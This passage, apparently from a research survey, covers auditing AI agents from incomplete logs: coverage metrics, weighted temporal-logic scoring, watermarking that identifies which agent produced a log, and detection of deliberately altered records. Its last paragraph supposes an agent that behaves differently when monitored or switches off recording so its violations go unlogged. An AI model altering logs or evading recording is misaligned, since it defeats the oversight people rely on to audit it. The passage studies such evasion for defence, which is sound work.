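An auditor can therefore sometimes prove a violation from a log that is too incomplete to prove compliance. One proven unapproved deletion is a violation no matter which other deletions are missing from the log, but a log that shows no violation could be missing an unapproved deletion. Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. If the agent's log could contain invented deletions, an entry in it would not prove a violation on its own.

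Zhao illustrates the difference with constructed records of an agent that sends emails. Company policy requires a person to use an authorisation server to approve each external email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so the email violates the policy. For another, the company lost the server's log, so the verdict is "undecidable". Like the tool call in chain 395, the chat confirmation is weak evidence because the agent's own system produced it.

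Dai and colleagues measured how much it helps to have a second record, an outside log of what passed between the harness and the model. On the runs with GPT-5.5, comparing this log with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the log, the AI examiner that best distinguished altered from unaltered records noticed 49% of alterations in a different set and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered records. A human panel noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

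### Measuring coverage and gaps

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define measures of how much an agent's record leaves out:

- *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all.
- *Record fidelity* is the average share of the required fields that survive for those actions.
- *Phase coverage* is the share of phases, such as a retry or a wait for approval, that the record shows.
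- *Gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time.
- *Policy decidability* is the share of policies that the record is sufficient to decide.

If an agent took ten relevant actions and the log shows eight of them, each with three of four required fields, action coverage is 80% and record fidelity is 75%. Phase coverage and gap burden also differ, since a record that shows nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

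High scores do not guarantee a verdict. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field a policy requires is missing from every relevant step, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. This follows almost directly from their definition, which is stricter than necessary for some policies. Suppose a deletion is allowed if someone approved it or the record was a duplicate. If the log shows that every deleted record was a duplicate, the missing approvals don't matter, and an algorithm that computes residual policies would find nothing left to check.

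The paper gives no values of these measures for any real system. Its evidence is indirect. A code analysis of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, and a gate that checks each tool call and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Action coverage is hard to measure partly because the auditor must know how many actions really occurred, which can't be determined from the log alone. The auditor needs an outside log like the one in *Hearsay*, or an estimate from the overlap between independent logs.

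### Scoring how well an agent followed a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each trace a score instead of a single verdict. They write a procedure as a set of constraints in first-order temporal logic, each with a weight. The score is

1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

If the deletion rule has a weight of 5 out of 10, an agent that breaks only this rule scores 0.5. If the weight is 1 out of 10, the same agent scores 0.9, so a high score does not mean that the agent followed the most important rule.

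The same constraints can block a tool call that would violate one of them. This works for the deletion rule but not for a rule such as "close every file you open", because a violation of that rule can't be confirmed until the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools. Calling tools in the wrong order was the most common failure for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Its average score was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for Qwen3-Next-80B, although only 43% of Qwen's answers were right.

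The score is calculated as if the trace were complete, so losing an *approve* can lower it and losing a forbidden call can raise it. For a trace with gaps, an auditor could report the lowest and highest scores over all complete traces compatible with it, as Pegoraro and colleagues do for alignment costs.

### What survives when steps are erased

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify which agent produced a log. At each step, the agent states a probability for every possible next step. AgentMark then uses a secret key to choose one so that the choice follows these probabilities and also encodes a few bits of an identifier. The paper models lost steps directly, assuming either that each step disappears from the log with some probability or that the log breaks off early.

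Each surviving bit gives one linear equation about the identifier. If the identifier has L bits and r bits survive, where r is at least L, the chance of recovering it is at least 1 − 2^−(r − L). Ten extra bits raise that chance to at least 99.9%. In a household simulation, each step carried about 1.2 bits, so a 32-bit identifier would need about 35 surviving steps to reach 99.9%.

AgentMark spreads the identifier over all the steps, so it does not matter which ones survive. An approval is not spread out in this way. If the only *approve* is missing from the log, the other steps may show which agent acted, but not whether anyone approved the deletion.

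### Which methods for gaps work for agents

Methods that assume nothing about how the agent chooses its actions transfer best. A state-set monitor's verdicts stay sound when the model is replaced, provided the trace marks its gaps. A harness could mark them by numbering every reply, call and refusal, but the numbering is only as trustworthy as the harness.

Assumptions about the tools also hold when the model changes, since a storage service that refuses unapproved deletions does so whichever model calls it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for military staff work in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. In that setting, users buy models as components, and the vendor decides when to update them. The users cannot retrain the models, but they can control the interface between the agent and other systems.

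Hidden Markov models are much less dependable, because they are fitted to the behavior of a particular agent. Suppose an update to the agent raised the probability of a *delete* in the "working" state of the earlier example from 2% to 10%. After *other*, gap, *delete*, the correct probability of a violation would be 39%, but a monitor still using the old hidden Markov model would report 11%. Differences between the AI models behind agents can also be large. On AgentDojo, the same five rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks, depending on which of 22 AI models produced the runs.

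Repairing a log to fit the required procedure could hide many violations, since the seven models in the AgentLTL tests passed only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

Rerunning the agent from the last recorded step doesn't recover the missing events. When Huang and colleagues reworded what the agent observed without changing the situation, its stated probabilities shifted considerably, and it chose the same next step only 49% of the time. Some of these differences may come from AgentMark itself, because it derives its random numbers from the observation.

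An agent's behaviour may also depend on whether it is monitored. In the AgentLTL tests, blocking a violating call with a warning raised the average score of five models and lowered that of two. Traces from a run with such a monitor therefore don't reliably show what the agent would do without one. Similarly, recording a random tenth of all runs gives a fair estimate of the violation rate only if the agent behaves the same in the other nine tenths. If the agent can detect when recording is off, or switch it off itself, violations may occur mostly while recording is off.
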